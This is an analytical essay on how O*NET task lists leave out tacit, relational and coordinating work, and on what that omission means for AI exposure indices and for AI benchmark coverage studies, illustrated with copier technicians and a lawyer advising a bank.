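When Orr's technicians couldn't find a fault, they sometimes resorted to "shotgunning", which meant replacing parts until the fault went away. They disliked this because the cause remained unknown and they learned nothing that would help next time. It also left them with little to tell the customer. Orr thought that technicians had to be able to explain what the machine had been doing and how they had fixed it to show that they had done the job professionally.

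Responsibility is partly a legal or social position that an employer or a court can give someone whether or not they are good at it. The competence is in knowing whether the work is sound enough to sign, explaining it to someone who is upset, and noticing in time that it was wrong. A task statement covers the work only until the output exists, and much of this happens later. Some inventories include the signature, with a verb such as "approve", but leave out answering for the document afterwards, which can take years.

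### Learning a particular workplace

In 1983 Suchman filmed Ronald Kaplan, a leading computational linguist, and Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, trying to copy an article on a Xerox machine that was supposed to be easy to use. They failed for more than an hour and a half. When the research centre's director later showed the film to managers at headquarters, one demanded to know whether he had found the men on the loading dock. The film mostly embarrassed the machine's designers, but it also illustrates how little general ability may help someone who doesn't know the equipment.

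People in most jobs go through a longer version of this. A new technician had to learn which machines malfunctioned and how, and which customers could describe a fault accurately. A rural technician might look after 30 or 40 types of machine, with only one or two machines of some types, while a colleague in Denver specialised in a few types.

O\*NET can't record knowledge that is specific to one office, because its task statements have to hold for an occupation across the whole country. They also leave out learning, which has no output of its own. In the first six months, a new employee may do every listed task, only more slowly and with more mistakes, and the list is the same in the first week as in the tenth year.

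### Unpacking a single statement

The lawyers' task statement "Interpret laws, rulings and regulations for individuals and businesses" includes advising a bank on a rule no court has tested. Suppose the bank's head of compliance emails the lawyer to ask, "Does the new rule apply to us?"

The lawyer first has to work out what the bank wants to know. The bank plans to launch a savings product in March, and it may be deciding whether to delay the launch, change the product, or go ahead and argue with the regulator later. Each option would call for different advice. A lawyer who answers only the email's literal question, with a correct "yes", has interpreted the regulation but given the bank little help with that decision.

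Then the lawyer needs the facts. The bank may have left out an embarrassing one, perhaps that it has already sold the product to a few hundred customers as a trial. To hear about this, the lawyer has to notice a hesitation on the phone and be someone the head of compliance is willing to tell. The lawyer will also rely on years of reading decisions to sense which arguments a court would find far-fetched. Textbooks teach the arguments, but a lawyer asked how to spot the far-fetched ones might give an answer as unreliable as those of Polanyi's subjects.

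A colleague in the tax department has advised the same bank on the assumption that the launch goes ahead in March, so someone has to make the two pieces of advice fit. No court has ruled, so the lawyer could keep researching indefinitely and must decide when another day of reading won't change the answer. Someone who has worked with this bank before will know that its risk committee reads only the first page. The lawyer then signs the advice, and may have to defend it in three years if the regulator disagrees.

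Other entries cover some of this. Singulariki's statements for lawyers include interviewing clients to establish the facts of a case and analysing probable outcomes using knowledge of precedents. O\*NET OnLine also links lawyers to a broader activity that includes meeting people to "provide information and clarify issues". But the interviewing statement concerns evidence for a legal action, and the bank isn't yet involved in one. No existing entry covers reconciling the tax advice, deciding to stop reading, or knowing about the first page.

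### What the WORKBank survey found

Orr's evidence is rich but covers one occupation. *Future of Work with AI Agents* gives a broader picture, though a much thinner one. Between January and May 2025 its researchers surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about 844 O\*NET tasks, and asked 52 AI experts to rate the same tasks. They called the resulting database WORKBank. The workers and experts placed each task on a five-level scale of human involvement:

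| Level | What the task requires |
|---|---|
| H1 | AI handles it alone |
| H2 | AI needs minimal human input for the best result |
| H3 | Person and AI are equal partners and do better together than either alone |
| H4 | AI needs human input to complete it |
| H5 | AI cannot function without continuous human involvement |

Before choosing a level, workers rated how much the task involved physical action, uncertainty or high-stakes decisions, specific expertise, and interpersonal communication or empathy. The tasks workers placed at H5 stood out for interpersonal communication, while those experts placed there stood out for both interpersonal communication and expertise. The questionnaire's broad definition of expertise included "unspoken wisdom".

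These results support the idea that relational work and tacit knowledge matter within listed tasks. The support is limited because the order of the questions may have strengthened the link. Someone who has just said that a task takes empathy will probably be more willing to say that it takes a person. The survey also had no rating for interpreting a request, articulation work or local knowledge. It covered accountability for the result only indirectly, through reasons that workers could tick, such as wanting to control high-stakes decisions or the need for oversight.

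Workers saw more need for people than the experts did on 47.5% of tasks, and the two groups agreed on 26.9%. Lawyers were among the ten occupations with the widest disagreement. They most often chose level H3, while the experts most often chose H2 for the same occupation. The lawyers may have been picturing the bank while the experts pictured the text of the regulation. The experts may also have had a better idea of what AI could do, or the lawyers may have preferred to believe they were needed. The experts didn't agree closely among themselves either, scoring 0.51 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

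The researchers also grouped tasks by general activity and ranked the activities by how much human involvement the experts thought they needed. Organising and planning work came first, followed by training others and then staffing. But these rankings are based on only six, four and six tasks respectively, compared with 117 for thinking creatively. The survey therefore has the least data on the activities where people seemed most necessary. This could be because O\*NET has few task statements about these activities, or because the researchers kept only tasks that a person can finish on a computer.

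The ratings are also dated. They describe AI as it stood in early 2025, when mathematicians and aerospace engineers were the only occupations for which the experts most often chose H5. The researchers expected this to change as AI improved. The survey can still show which properties people associated with needing a human, though those associations may have changed too.

### Are these further tasks, or parts of the listed ones?

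A sceptic could accept all of this and still deny that anything is missing from the list. The technicians looked through the rubbish to repair the copier, and "repair copiers" is on the list. The lawyer who gets the bank to admit to its trial sales is interpreting the regulation, and doing it well. It is sensible for an inventory to list what people get done and leave open how they do it. WORKBank fits this view, since it treats empathy and expertise as properties that a listed task can have to varying degrees.

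The objection is right about a lot. If each of the lawyers' 22 rated tasks went to a different contractor, who did it perfectly and took no interest in anything else, the contractors must have had whatever tacit knowledge the tasks needed or found a way around it. The same is true of taste, and of most of the reading of people that happens within a task. The list already covers these competences, so adding "exercise judgement" as a twenty-third task would count the same work twice.

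But some work would be left over. Each contractor's part would be perfect, so nobody would reconcile the tax advice with the regulatory advice. Nobody would have decided which of the 22 tasks the bank's email called for. The bank would also have to explain its business 22 times, and might not tell every contractor about the trial sales. Articulation work, much problem framing and the slow building of trust are therefore at least partly work beyond the tasks themselves. So were the technicians' lunches, which prepared people for repairs nobody had yet asked for.

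A forecaster needs to know whether a missing competence is part of a listed task or is additional work, because the remedies differ. If it is part of a listed task, an AI that does the task properly in a real office has dealt with it, and the forecaster needs a more realistic test of that task. If it is additional work, an AI could do everything on the list and the employer would still need somebody, so the list needs more tasks. Time diaries could help to sort some cases. Teaching a customer to load paper takes minutes that a researcher can count separately from the repair, but recognising a familiar fault takes no separate time.

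The time a task takes is a poor measure of the responsibility it carries, though. The lawyer signs the advice in a few seconds, and most advice is never questioned later. But if there were a mistake in how two of the 22 contractors' parts fit together, the bank might have nobody to hold responsible.

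## How do exposure studies treat work that is not on the list?

Exposure studies average their ratings over the tasks on a list, so unlisted work, such as the copier technicians' lunches or reconciling the lawyer's advice with the tax department's, gets no rating. Leaving it out of the average has the same effect as assuming that it is exactly as exposed to AI as the rest of the job.

*Indexing the Impact of AI within the O\*NET System* (Putka, Voss and Lewis, 2026) reviewed 19 major studies of AI's impact on work and found that most relied heavily on O\*NET data. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that the studies use different O\*NET variables, so unlisted work drops out of them at different stages.

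### Bottlenecks and abilities

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of US employment was at high risk of automation. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they read O\*NET's task descriptions for 70 occupations and labelled each as automatable or not. They argued that three "engineering bottlenecks" held automation back: perception and manipulation, creative intelligence, and social intelligence. They represented these with nine O\*NET variables, such as finger dexterity, originality and persuasion. They then trained a statistical model to predict the labels from these variables and used it to estimate the probability of automation for each of 702 occupations.

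Some unlisted work could still affect the result, because the nine variables describe whole occupations. Lawyers would probably rate highly on negotiation even though no task statement covers getting a client company's two directors to agree. But people labelled the occupations by reading task lists, and the model was trained to reproduce their labels. If gaps in the task lists made them too ready to call an occupation automatable, the model would repeat the mistake for similar occupations. The nine variables also omit articulation work and knowledge of a particular workplace.

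Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans built the 2021 index that rates O\*NET's 52 abilities instead of its tasks. They chose ten applications of AI, such as image recognition and translation, and asked online survey workers how closely each one related to each ability. An occupation's score depended on how much it needed the related abilities.

A missing task affects this index less, because someone rating an occupation's abilities can consider the whole job. But abilities are very general. Both a call-centre worker and a judge need oral comprehension, and rating the level each needs captures only part of the difference between their jobs. The scores are also relative, so they rank occupations by exposure but don't give the share of work that AI could do, which someone forecasting AGI needs to know.

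### The halved-time rule

Eloundou and colleagues rated tasks instead, and asked a more definite question about each one. Would access to a large language model at least halve the time the task takes, with no loss of quality? Each answer put the task in a class, and the study's intermediate measure gave each class a number of points:

| Class | What halves the time | Points |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | Nothing | 0 |
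| E1 | A language model alone | 1 |
| E2 | Software built on top of a language model | 0.5 |
| E3 | A language model that can also process images | 0.5 |

An occupation's exposure is the weighted average of its tasks' points, where core tasks have a weight of 1 and supplemental tasks 0.5:

exposure = Σ (weight × points) / Σ weight

Both sums include only the listed tasks, so unlisted work drops out at this step. The headline figures, that 80% of workers have at least a tenth of their tasks exposed and 19% have at least half, come from giving every worker in an occupation the same score and counting the workers who reach each threshold.

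If an occupation has ten core tasks, of which three are rated E1, four E2 and three E0, its exposure is (3 + 4 × 0.5) / 10, or 50%. The half weight for E2 tasks, which need extra software, is a convention. Exposure would be 30% if they had no weight and 70% if they had full weight. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), which uses the same ratings, counts both E1 and E2 tasks as exposed.

The credit given to E2 tasks can determine whether a new index shows more exposure than the old one. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, had seven newer models rate all 18,796 O\*NET tasks, and adjusted the results to fit data on how people use Claude. Their index counted fewer exposed workers than the 2023 scores did when E2 tasks got half a point, but more when they got none. They concluded that no data can determine how much credit to give for software that nobody has built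 yet.

The time threshold is also a convention. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) requires a saving of 25% instead of 50%, so a task that AI shortens by a third counts as exposed in that study but not under the original rule.

Raters also have to decide where a task ends. Suppose a lawyer takes four hours to draft a memo. With AI the draft takes one hour, but the lawyer then spends two hours checking the citations. AI has cut the drafting time by 75%, which easily passes the test, but if checking counts as part of drafting, the saving is only 25% and the task fails. The task statement doesn't specify whether drafting includes checking, so two careful raters could score the task differently even if they agree about what AI can do.

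### What happened to the warning

Eloundou and colleagues acknowledged that it was unclear whether a task-based approach "systematically omits certain categories of skills or tasks that are tacitly required" to do a job competently. They added that their analysis would "largely be invalidated" if tasks turned out to be a poor description of how people do most of the work in an occupation.

Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Exposure Scores* that later users of the scores often omit such warnings. They traced the use of the scores in studies by universities, governments and AI companies, some of them outside the United States. A Danish study could examine only the occupations that matched the American classification cleanly, and a British one had to assume that American occupations were equivalent to British ones. Lund and colleagues also noticed that O\*NET has no separate category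 for data workers, the people who prepare the material that AI systems learn from, often in poorer countries. The scores therefore do not measure the exposure of some of the people whose work AI depends on.

The main studies that record what people do with AI also start from the list. When Anthropic matches Claude conversations to O\*NET tasks, it counts a task as in use only if the task appears at least 100 times and Eloundou and colleagues gave it at least half a point. Mouchel and colleagues point out that a task Eloundou and colleagues rated E0 in 2023 therefore stays at zero however much people use Claude for it. Only 7.6% of the matched tasks register any use.

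Surveys can have a similar limit. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* draws on nearly 14,000 workers surveyed between August 2025 and May 2026. The researchers showed each worker the ten activities that O\*NET ranks as most important for their occupation, then asked which ones the worker did and which ones AI regularly helped with. A manager who uses a chatbot to rehearse an awkward conversation with a colleague could report that use only if it resembled one of the ten activities.

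Studies can also exclude work that is on the list, and the filters in *Future of Work with AI Agents* removed most of it. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (2026) describes similar filters, but without the rule about monthly tasks, and kept 10,131 tasks. It also reports that the model used to identify computer-based occupations sometimes excluded nursing and teaching, which other researchers widely recognise as exposed to AI.

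### How large is the error?

Suppose a share u of an occupation's work is missing from the list. The occupation's true exposure is then an average of the listed and unlisted parts:

true exposure = (1 − u) × E(listed) + u × E(unlisted)

A study that rates only the list reports E(listed). Subtracting the true exposure from this gives the error:

error = u × (E(listed) − E(unlisted))

The study overstates exposure if AI can help less with the missing work than with the listed work, and understates it if AI can help more. If AI can help equally with both, the omission causes no error, however much work is missing.

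TaskNet's interviews give a rough value for u, since O\*NET's list missed 21% of the tasks that workers reported. For an occupation with a listed exposure of 50%, true exposure is 39.5% (0.79 × 50%) if AI can help with none of the missing work and 60.5% (21 points more) if it can help with all of it, so the reported 50% could be wrong by up to 10.5 points in either direction.

That 21% is a share of reports, not hours. A two-minute phone call and a day of drafting can each be one report, so unlisted work's share of working time could be much smaller or larger. In *Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks*, Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) assumed that listed tasks fill seven hours of an eight-hour day, leaving the last hour for unrecognised tasks, commuting, lunch and breaks. If unlisted work took up that whole hour, u would be 12.5% and the range would narrow to between about 44%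 and 56%. But they chose the seven-hour figure to make their method work and did not measure it.

The range is lopsided for occupations whose listed exposure is far from 50%. With the same 21% of work missing, if the listed exposure is 80%, the true figure could be anywhere from 63% to 84%, so the study could overstate exposure by much more than it could understate it. If the listed exposure is 10%, the true figure is between 8% and 29%, and the larger risk is that the study has missed work AI can do.

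This affects the two headline shares differently. An occupation with a listed exposure between about 37% and 63% could be on either side of the 50% line, so the figure of 19% of workers depends heavily on what the missing work is like. Omissions could raise the 80% figure, but they could lower it only through occupations with a listed exposure between 10% and 12.7%. Occupations above that range stay over the 10% line even if AI can help with none of the missing work.

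Leaving out unlisted work could make exposure studies overstate or understate exposure. Much of this work involves trust, coordination and judgement, which AI may be worse at. But people also do a lot of unlisted work that AI could easily speed up, such as chasing replies or writing up a meeting for those who missed it.

In TaskNet, switching to the fuller task lists raised some exposure estimates and lowered others, according to EconoTimes, which doesn't report the sizes of the changes. The new lists also reworded some of O\*NET's tasks, so some estimates may have changed because raters understood a task differently, not because work was added. Errors in opposite directions would partly cancel in a national total, but they would still mislead someone who wanted to know about one occupation. The six occupations studied are too few to show how well the errors cancel across the economy.

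### Counting hours instead of tasks

Eloundou and colleagues gave every core task the same weight, so a task that takes five minutes a week counted as much as one that fills most of the day. By this method, 44% of massage therapists' tasks are exposed, including planning treatment, keeping records and referring clients to other therapists. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues estimate that these tasks take up 16% of a therapist's working time. Therapists spend most of the rest on tasks such as massage.

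Actuaries are the opposite case. Only 37% of their tasks are highly exposed, but those tasks, such as analysing statistics and calculating premiums, take up most of their day, so their exposure by time is 89%. Weighting by time lowered exposure for most occupations and raised it for the most exposed ones. It also replaced 11 of the 25 most exposed occupations. Nine of the 11 that left the list were clerical or customer service jobs, and the replacements included analytical jobs such as economist and statistician.

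O\*NET records how often workers do a task but not how long it takes, so *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work* (Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) treats every occurrence as equally long. It counts a task that workers do several times a day as happening 780 times a year, and a "more than yearly" task as happening four times. If an accountant answers 780 three-minute emails a year and prepares four sets of quarterly accounts at 40 hours each, the emails take 39 hours and the accounts take 160, yet the emails get 195 times the weight. Bouquet and Sheffi acknowledge that their method may give too little weight to long, infrequent work.

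To estimate durations, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had a language model compare pairs of tasks and pick the longer one. They then calculated durations that fitted the resulting order and added up to seven hours a day. For 64% of occupations, no durations fitted the whole order, so they dropped part of it. They also asked 10 or 11 workers in each of five occupations to make the same comparisons. The workers' order and the calculated one agreed about as well as a typical worker agreed with the group. This agreement supports the order more than the hours, because drafting a contract could take twice as long as a phone call or fifty times as long without changing the order. The 89% for actuaries is probably best read as "most of the day".

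Weighting tasks by time does not account for work missing from the list. In both methods, an occupation's time shares add up to 100% across the listed tasks, so the time workers spend on unlisted tasks is assigned to the listed ones. The weights can also reduce the influence of some human competences that are on the list. The actuarial tasks with low exposure include negotiating terms, explaining contract changes to customers and testifying before public agencies, which take little time and so have little effect on the score. That is reasonable for estimating how many hours AI could save, but an insurer deciding whether it still needs an actuary may care a great deal about who will testify.

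### How stable are the ratings?

The error formula assumes that the ratings of the listed tasks are correct. If raters overstate the exposure of those tasks by an amount m, the total error becomes:

error = m + u × (E(listed) − E(unlisted))

where E(listed) now means the true exposure of the listed tasks. In the example with 21% missing and a listed exposure of 50%, omissions could account for at most 10.5 points. There are good reasons to think that errors in the ratings are often larger.

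Lund and colleagues report a test by Yin and others (2026), who applied the original rubric to O\*NET tasks using ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. The highest average exposure among the three models was 3.6 times the lowest. No plausible amount of missing work would produce a gap that wide. Part of the reason may be that people wrote the rubric with GPT-4 in mind, but it refers only to "a language model". When a newer model applies the rubric, that phrase could mean GPT-4, the newer model itself or something in between.

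The ratings diverged most for supervisors and for jobs that mix mental and physical work. Lund and colleagues take this as early support for the view that lists do worst where tacit knowledge, relationships and judgement count most. The pattern also fits a simpler explanation. Everyone agrees that a language model can proofread and cannot lay bricks, so ratings of purely verbal or purely physical work have little room to differ. Disagreement would therefore be greatest for mixed jobs even if tacit knowledge played no part. To separate the two explanations, a study would have to compare jobs with similar average scores but different amounts of supervision.

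A single model can also classify the same task differently when its settings change. In *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) changed only the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, and more than 20% of the tasks changed class. They attribute this to the lack of evidence in the prompt, since short task descriptions often leave out the difficulty, tools and setting of the work. When they added news reports, research abstracts and O\*NET's information about the workplace, fewer than 1.6% of tasks changed class.

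Stable answers can still be wrong, particularly if each run uses the same news stories. The researchers had people and other AI models compare ratings made with and without evidence, and both groups preferred the ratings with evidence in over 72% of the cases where the two ratings differed. The evidence also tended to lower the exposure ratings and bring them closer to how much people use Claude. This suggests ratings based on a sentence alone are too high, although low use can also mean that employers have been slow to adopt AI.

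Human experts have trouble with short descriptions too. In July 2022 the OECD asked 12 computer scientists how confident they were that AI could do 13 tasks from German and American vocational and licensing tests. Kalamova's *Assessing AI capabilities on occupational tests* reports that they found some of the descriptions ambiguous. One task was to create a 3D model with design software, but the description didn't specify whether the object was a cup or a car. Some experts searched the internet to find out what the work involved. They still rated the tasks, and a majority agreed on nine of the 13, but individual experts' average ratings ranged from 30% to 73%.

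Most of the tasks with short descriptions got higher ratings than those with long ones. The experts were 35% confident that AI could do a manicure, which had a short description, and 19% confident about chemically waving hair, which had a detailed one. Kalamova suggests that a short description may make a task look simpler than it is. But a manicure may also be easier for a robot than applying chemicals to someone's head, and 13 tasks are too few to tell. If short descriptions do raise ratings, O\*NET would be badly affected, since each of its descriptions is a single sentence.

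So far this evidence suggests that thin descriptions make exposure scores too high. The age of the scores makes them too low, because many analyses still use the 2023 scores, which describe what GPT-4 could do, and AI can now do far more. Lund and colleagues put the improvement at 26% on an index of AI capabilities compiled by the research group Epoch AI. That figure can't be used to correct an exposure score, because a model that scores 26% higher doesn't necessarily speed up 26% more tasks. Forecasters who use the old scores therefore lack a good measure of either error.

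One response is to combine several indices. According to Lund and colleagues, Frank and others (2025) compared a decade of exposure measures and found them only weakly correlated with one another, some negatively. They then built a weighted combination of five, which predicted unemployment risk better than any single one. Weak correlation doesn't show that every index is bad, since one from 2013 and one from 2023 measure different technologies. But combining indices reduces only the errors they don't share, so if all of them start from O\*NET, the combination still gives no weight to work that O\*NET leaves out.

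### Does a task statement reveal tacit knowledge?

Another way to deal with the missing competences is to score them directly. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, wanted an index that would last longer than any particular model, and so rated tasks on how suitable they are for automation in general. Three AI models gave each of about 19,000 O\*NET tasks a score from 0 to 2 on each of four factors:

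- **Performance variance:** how much people differ in their ability to do the task. Schaal follows the theory that evolution has had little time to perfect skills in which people differ widely, such as mathematics, and that machines can match them more easily.
- **Data abundance:** how much digital training data exists for the task.
- **Tacit knowledge:** how much of it the task requires.
- **Algorithmic gap:** whether the human brain is naturally better suited to the task than a neural network.

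The index is the plain average of the four. Management, science and engineering scored as the most exposed, and maintenance, farming and construction as the least. The scores correlate at 0.72 with those from Eloundou and colleagues, but negatively with three indices that predate large language models, including Frey and Osborne's.

Including tacit knowledge is an improvement on a rule that considers only time, but averaging it with the other three factors limits how much it can matter. If a high score means that a task is easy to automate, a task that depends entirely on tacit knowledge but gets full marks on the other factors would score 1.5 out of 2, which makes it look highly automatable. But if AI couldn't acquire the tacit knowledge, it couldn't do the task, and the right score would be close to zero. Mouchel and colleagues handle this better by having their models split each task into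 smaller steps and base the rating on the step that takes up most of the time. That would still miss an essential competence that takes little time to use.

A more basic difficulty is that the scores can reflect knowledge that is not in the task statements. Each prompt contained the occupation's name, one task statement, and instructions with examples. O\*NET's statement about interpreting laws and regulations doesn't mention sensing which arguments a court would find far-fetched, so a model that rates it high for tacit knowledge must be relying on what its training data contain about lawyers.

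A language model could probably rate surgeons above data-entry clerks for tacit knowledge, because people have written a great deal about which jobs take years of experience. This may be enough to compare occupations. But the model will do worst on jobs that few people have written about or that outsiders misjudge. Before Orr's study, most descriptions of copier repair would have suggested that technicians followed a manual, so a model trained on them would presumably have rated the job low on tacit knowledge.

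Schaal points out that the models' scores agreed more closely for tacit knowledge than for the other factors. This is weak evidence that the scores were accurate, because the models learned from much of the same text and would share its mistakes. Schaal did not check the scores against human ratings, and acknowledges that the models may have relied on superficial features of job names. One of the three models gave high exposure to nearly every job with "technician" in its title, including pharmacy and forest technicians. The paper is also inconsistent about whether jobs with more tacit knowledge pay more or less, perhaps because it sometimes refers to the knowledge itself and sometimes to a score in which more knowledge means less exposure.

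Someone could test how much the models rely on job titles by giving them the same task statement under different titles. If "Review final layouts and suggest improvements, as needed" got a much higher score for an art director than for an office assistant, the models would be rating mostly the title. That might be reasonable, since an art director's review probably does take more experience. But titles can't capture differences within an occupation. The lawyer advising the tenant and the one advising the bank have the same title and the same task statement, so they must get the same score in the index.

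## Which parts of human work do AI benchmarks test?

Benchmarks test AI on tasks directly, whereas exposure ratings rely on guessing from a single sentence whether AI can do a task. But a benchmark score covers only the work that somebody has turned into test items. Two recent studies compared those items with O\*NET's description of American work, and both found that benchmarks test most of that work barely or not at all.

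### Where the test items are

In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) collected 43 benchmarks for AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task in several steps, for example by using a web browser. Many of the benchmarks' 72,342 items were very similar, so the researchers drew items in small batches until new batches added almost nothing to the range of work covered. This left 10,288 items. A language model then matched each item to O\*NET's 23 job families and 41 general work activities. An item could match several of each. People who checked a sample agreed with the model about nine times in ten.

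Computing and mathematics dominate the test items, although the paper puts them at 7.6% of US employment. *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work*, a summary of the study, reports 8,622 matches for this job family and 3,186 for office and administrative support. Since computing employs 5.2 million people and office support 18.2 million, computing has more than nine times as many test items per worker. Accounts of the research give different figures, but computing is heavily over-represented in all of them. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026), for example, cites it as finding that computing receives 39.7% of benchmarking effort but accounts for 3.5% of jobs.

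Other office jobs also involve a lot of computer work, so a lack of it doesn't explain the imbalance. Wang and colleagues had a model label O\*NET's tasks as digital or physical. It labelled 88% of management work digital, but management accounts for only 1.4% of the benchmark items. Law is 70% digital and accounts for 0.3%. These digital shares may be too high, because the model had only two labels to choose from and some tasks, such as settling a quarrel between two departments, fit neither. Some of the management work that benchmarks omit may therefore be hard to test on a computer.

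Most of the attention in AI benchmarks goes to two narrow activities out of the 41, "Getting Information" and "Working with Computers", which account for 3.1% and 2.4% of employment. These shares come from dividing employment among the activities according to how important each one is in each occupation, so they don't show how many people do each activity. An even split would give every activity about 2.4%, so neither share is unusually large or small. The whole category "Interacting with Others", which includes coordinating, advising and staffing, gets very little attention. Only two of the 43 benchmarks are mainly about social interaction, and they supplied 340 of the 10,288 sampled items.

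Coverage looks much better if one matching item is enough, with the benchmarks then reaching 13 of 23 job families (56.5%) and 35 of 41 activities (85.4%). *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) sorts 452 public benchmarks by work activity and finds at least one for 24 of the 41 activities and none for the other 17, which are physical and managerial. But a match can mean very little. The 21 benchmarks the paper lists under "Assisting and Caring for Others" include several versions of a multiple-choice exam and a translation test.

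### Counting tasks and hours

Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* maps benchmarks to individual O\*NET tasks. A language model tagged each test prompt from 29 benchmarks with every task it seemed to match, and a task counts as covered if at least five prompts were tagged with it. The threshold gives some protection against stray tags, and one or two prompts would be little evidence of how reliably AI does a task. Human experts checked the tags, but only for Mercor's own benchmarks.

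By this rule, the benchmarks cover 924 of 18,797 tasks, or 4.9%. The covered tasks belong to 208 of the 923 occupations, and these occupations average four or five covered tasks out of about twenty. Mercor used estimates of time per task from Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues to convert tasks into hours, and concluded that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage. That 90% can include tasks that the benchmarks do test, since a task with four prompts counts as uncovered.

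Mercor warns that the figures are provisional. Adding a benchmark to the list can only raise coverage, so an incomplete list understates coverage, and Mercor can't say by how much. Mercor also limited the number of benchmarks per job family, which lowers coverage for software in particular.

The third reason for caution is that Mercor excluded saturated benchmarks, those on which the best models already score near the top. A task can therefore disappear from the map once AI passes every test of it. Because a blank may mean either that nobody has tested the work or that AI already does well on the tests, the 90% doesn't measure the share of work that AI can't do.

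Mercor also has a commercial interest in the result. It makes money by connecting experts to AI labs and runs its own benchmarks, so a map full of gaps helps advertise its services. But it publishes its selection criteria, and most of the benchmarks are public, so other researchers could repeat much of the count.

The two maps seem to disagree about some professions:

| Job family | Share of items (Wang and colleagues) | Occupations covered (Mercor) |
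|---|---|---|
| Legal | 0.3% | 5 of 7 |
| Management | 1.4% | 21 of 56 |
| Architecture and engineering | 0.7% | 19 of 56 |

The contrast is largest for law, but the two columns measure different things. Wang and colleagues report how testing effort is divided, while Mercor reports whether an occupation has any task with five prompts. A few dozen well-chosen legal prompts could therefore cover most legal occupations by Mercor's measure while making up a tiny fraction of all test items. The lists of benchmarks also differ, and Mercor's includes its own tests of corporate law.

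### How work gets chosen for testing

Wang and colleagues attribute the imbalance mainly to "methodological convenience". Benchmark builders prefer work they can specify in a written instruction and check easily. Automatic tests can check a programmer's code, whereas checking a manager's reorganisation might take two years, and people might disagree about the result.

Mercor's explanation is more economic. A task is more likely to be on its map if the occupation's total wages are large, and Mercor concludes that AI researchers are starting with the biggest labour markets. Its benchmarks cover lawyers' tasks heavily but barely touch those of legal secretaries and court clerks, which are similarly exposed to AI. Mercor picked benchmarks for their economic relevance, which may explain part of this pattern. The two explanations are compatible, because researchers could choose professions for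 economic reasons and then test the parts of each profession that are convenient to test.

The usual recipe for a benchmark supports the point about convenience. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes it as text-only tasks with easily graded answers, which human experts can do in several hours and still do better than AI. This leaves out part of the work of the lawyer advising a bank on an untested rule. A benchmark builder could supply the rule, the facts and a marking scheme, but it would be much harder to test whether the bank gradually comes to trust the lawyer with an embarrassing fact, and grading that could take months.

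Benchmark builders also select tasks by difficulty. A test that every model passes, or every model fails, can't show which model is better, so builders look for tasks that are just within reach. In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, Greg Burnham, who leads the group's benchmarking team, suggests releasing a few of the harder items early and moving to another project if AI solves them. This is sensible for tracking progress, but it produces a sample of tasks near the limit of what AI can do, which may look nothing like the work people in the occupation do in an ordinary week.

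Benchmark design is changing, partly because AI has solved so many of the old tests. Epoch AI recommends giving up at least one of the usual features, such as easy grading, and some newer benchmarks pay people to judge the output. Paying graders was impractical when a benchmark had a thousand items but is more affordable for a small set of long projects.

Another way to cover more work activities is to have AI write the tests. Wan and colleagues built a system that generates tests for all 2,087 of O\*NET's detailed work activities, at an estimated cost of under $1,000. They had a model check that each prompt reflected what a worker would do and contained all the information needed to answer it. The second check makes the tests fair, but it also removes the work of finding out what the client has left out, so a suite made this way could cover every occupation in the country without testing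 that competence in any of them.

### Reading an average score

An average benchmark score weights each field by its number of items. Suppose half the items in a suite are about computing, and an AI passes 90% of those and 40% of the rest. Its average is 65%. If computing were instead weighted at 7.6%, its share of employment according to Wang and colleagues, the average would be 44%. If the two pass rates were swapped, the suite's average would still be 65%, but the employment-weighted average would be 86%. The imbalance can therefore make AI look better or worse than it is, unless it does equally well in every field.

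Reweighting can't supply a score for work that has no items, or undo the selection of items by difficulty. A score of 50% on a legal benchmark doesn't mean that AI can do half of legal work, because the builders may have removed the easy items. Removing them makes the score lower than AI would get on a lawyer's ordinary tasks, while leaving out work that is hard to grade may make it higher. Without a representative sample, nobody can tell which effect is larger. Since builders replace saturated tests with harder ones, scores on the newest benchmarks could stay near the middle for years while AI improves rapidly.

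The label on a score can also mislead. Hua, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Design and Report Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, point out that a "legal" or "healthcare" score may come from a small subset of what people in the field do, and that a single total doesn't show which activities the test required. For example, a benchmark may include coordination only as scheduling. A map could record this as a test of coordination, though scheduling a meeting is usually easier than getting the two sides to agree in it. Hua and colleagues want benchmark reports to name the activity each benchmark represents and the parts of that activity it leaves out.

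### Work missing from both maps

Both maps use O\*NET as their measure of all work. No task statement covers reconciling a lawyer's advice with the tax department's, so the lack of a test for it doesn't lower the coverage figure. The work is missing from the denominator, the total against which the maps measure coverage. If a share u of work is unlisted, then:

true coverage = (1 − u) × coverage of listed work + u × coverage of unlisted work

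If 21% of work is unlisted, as TaskNet's interviews roughly suggested, and benchmarks cover 10% of listed work and none of the unlisted work, true coverage is 7.9%. The difference matters little while nearly all work is untested. But if benchmarks eventually covered all listed work, measured coverage would be 100% and true coverage 79%. The error grows as measured coverage rises, so it would be largest when forecasters had most reason to trust the benchmarks.

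Some benchmarks may happen to test work that O\*NET doesn't list, but such work would be hard to record on the maps. Wang and colleagues used a model to match benchmark items to job families, and it found no match for 8% of the items. Many of these may have nothing to do with work, while others may involve work missing from O\*NET.

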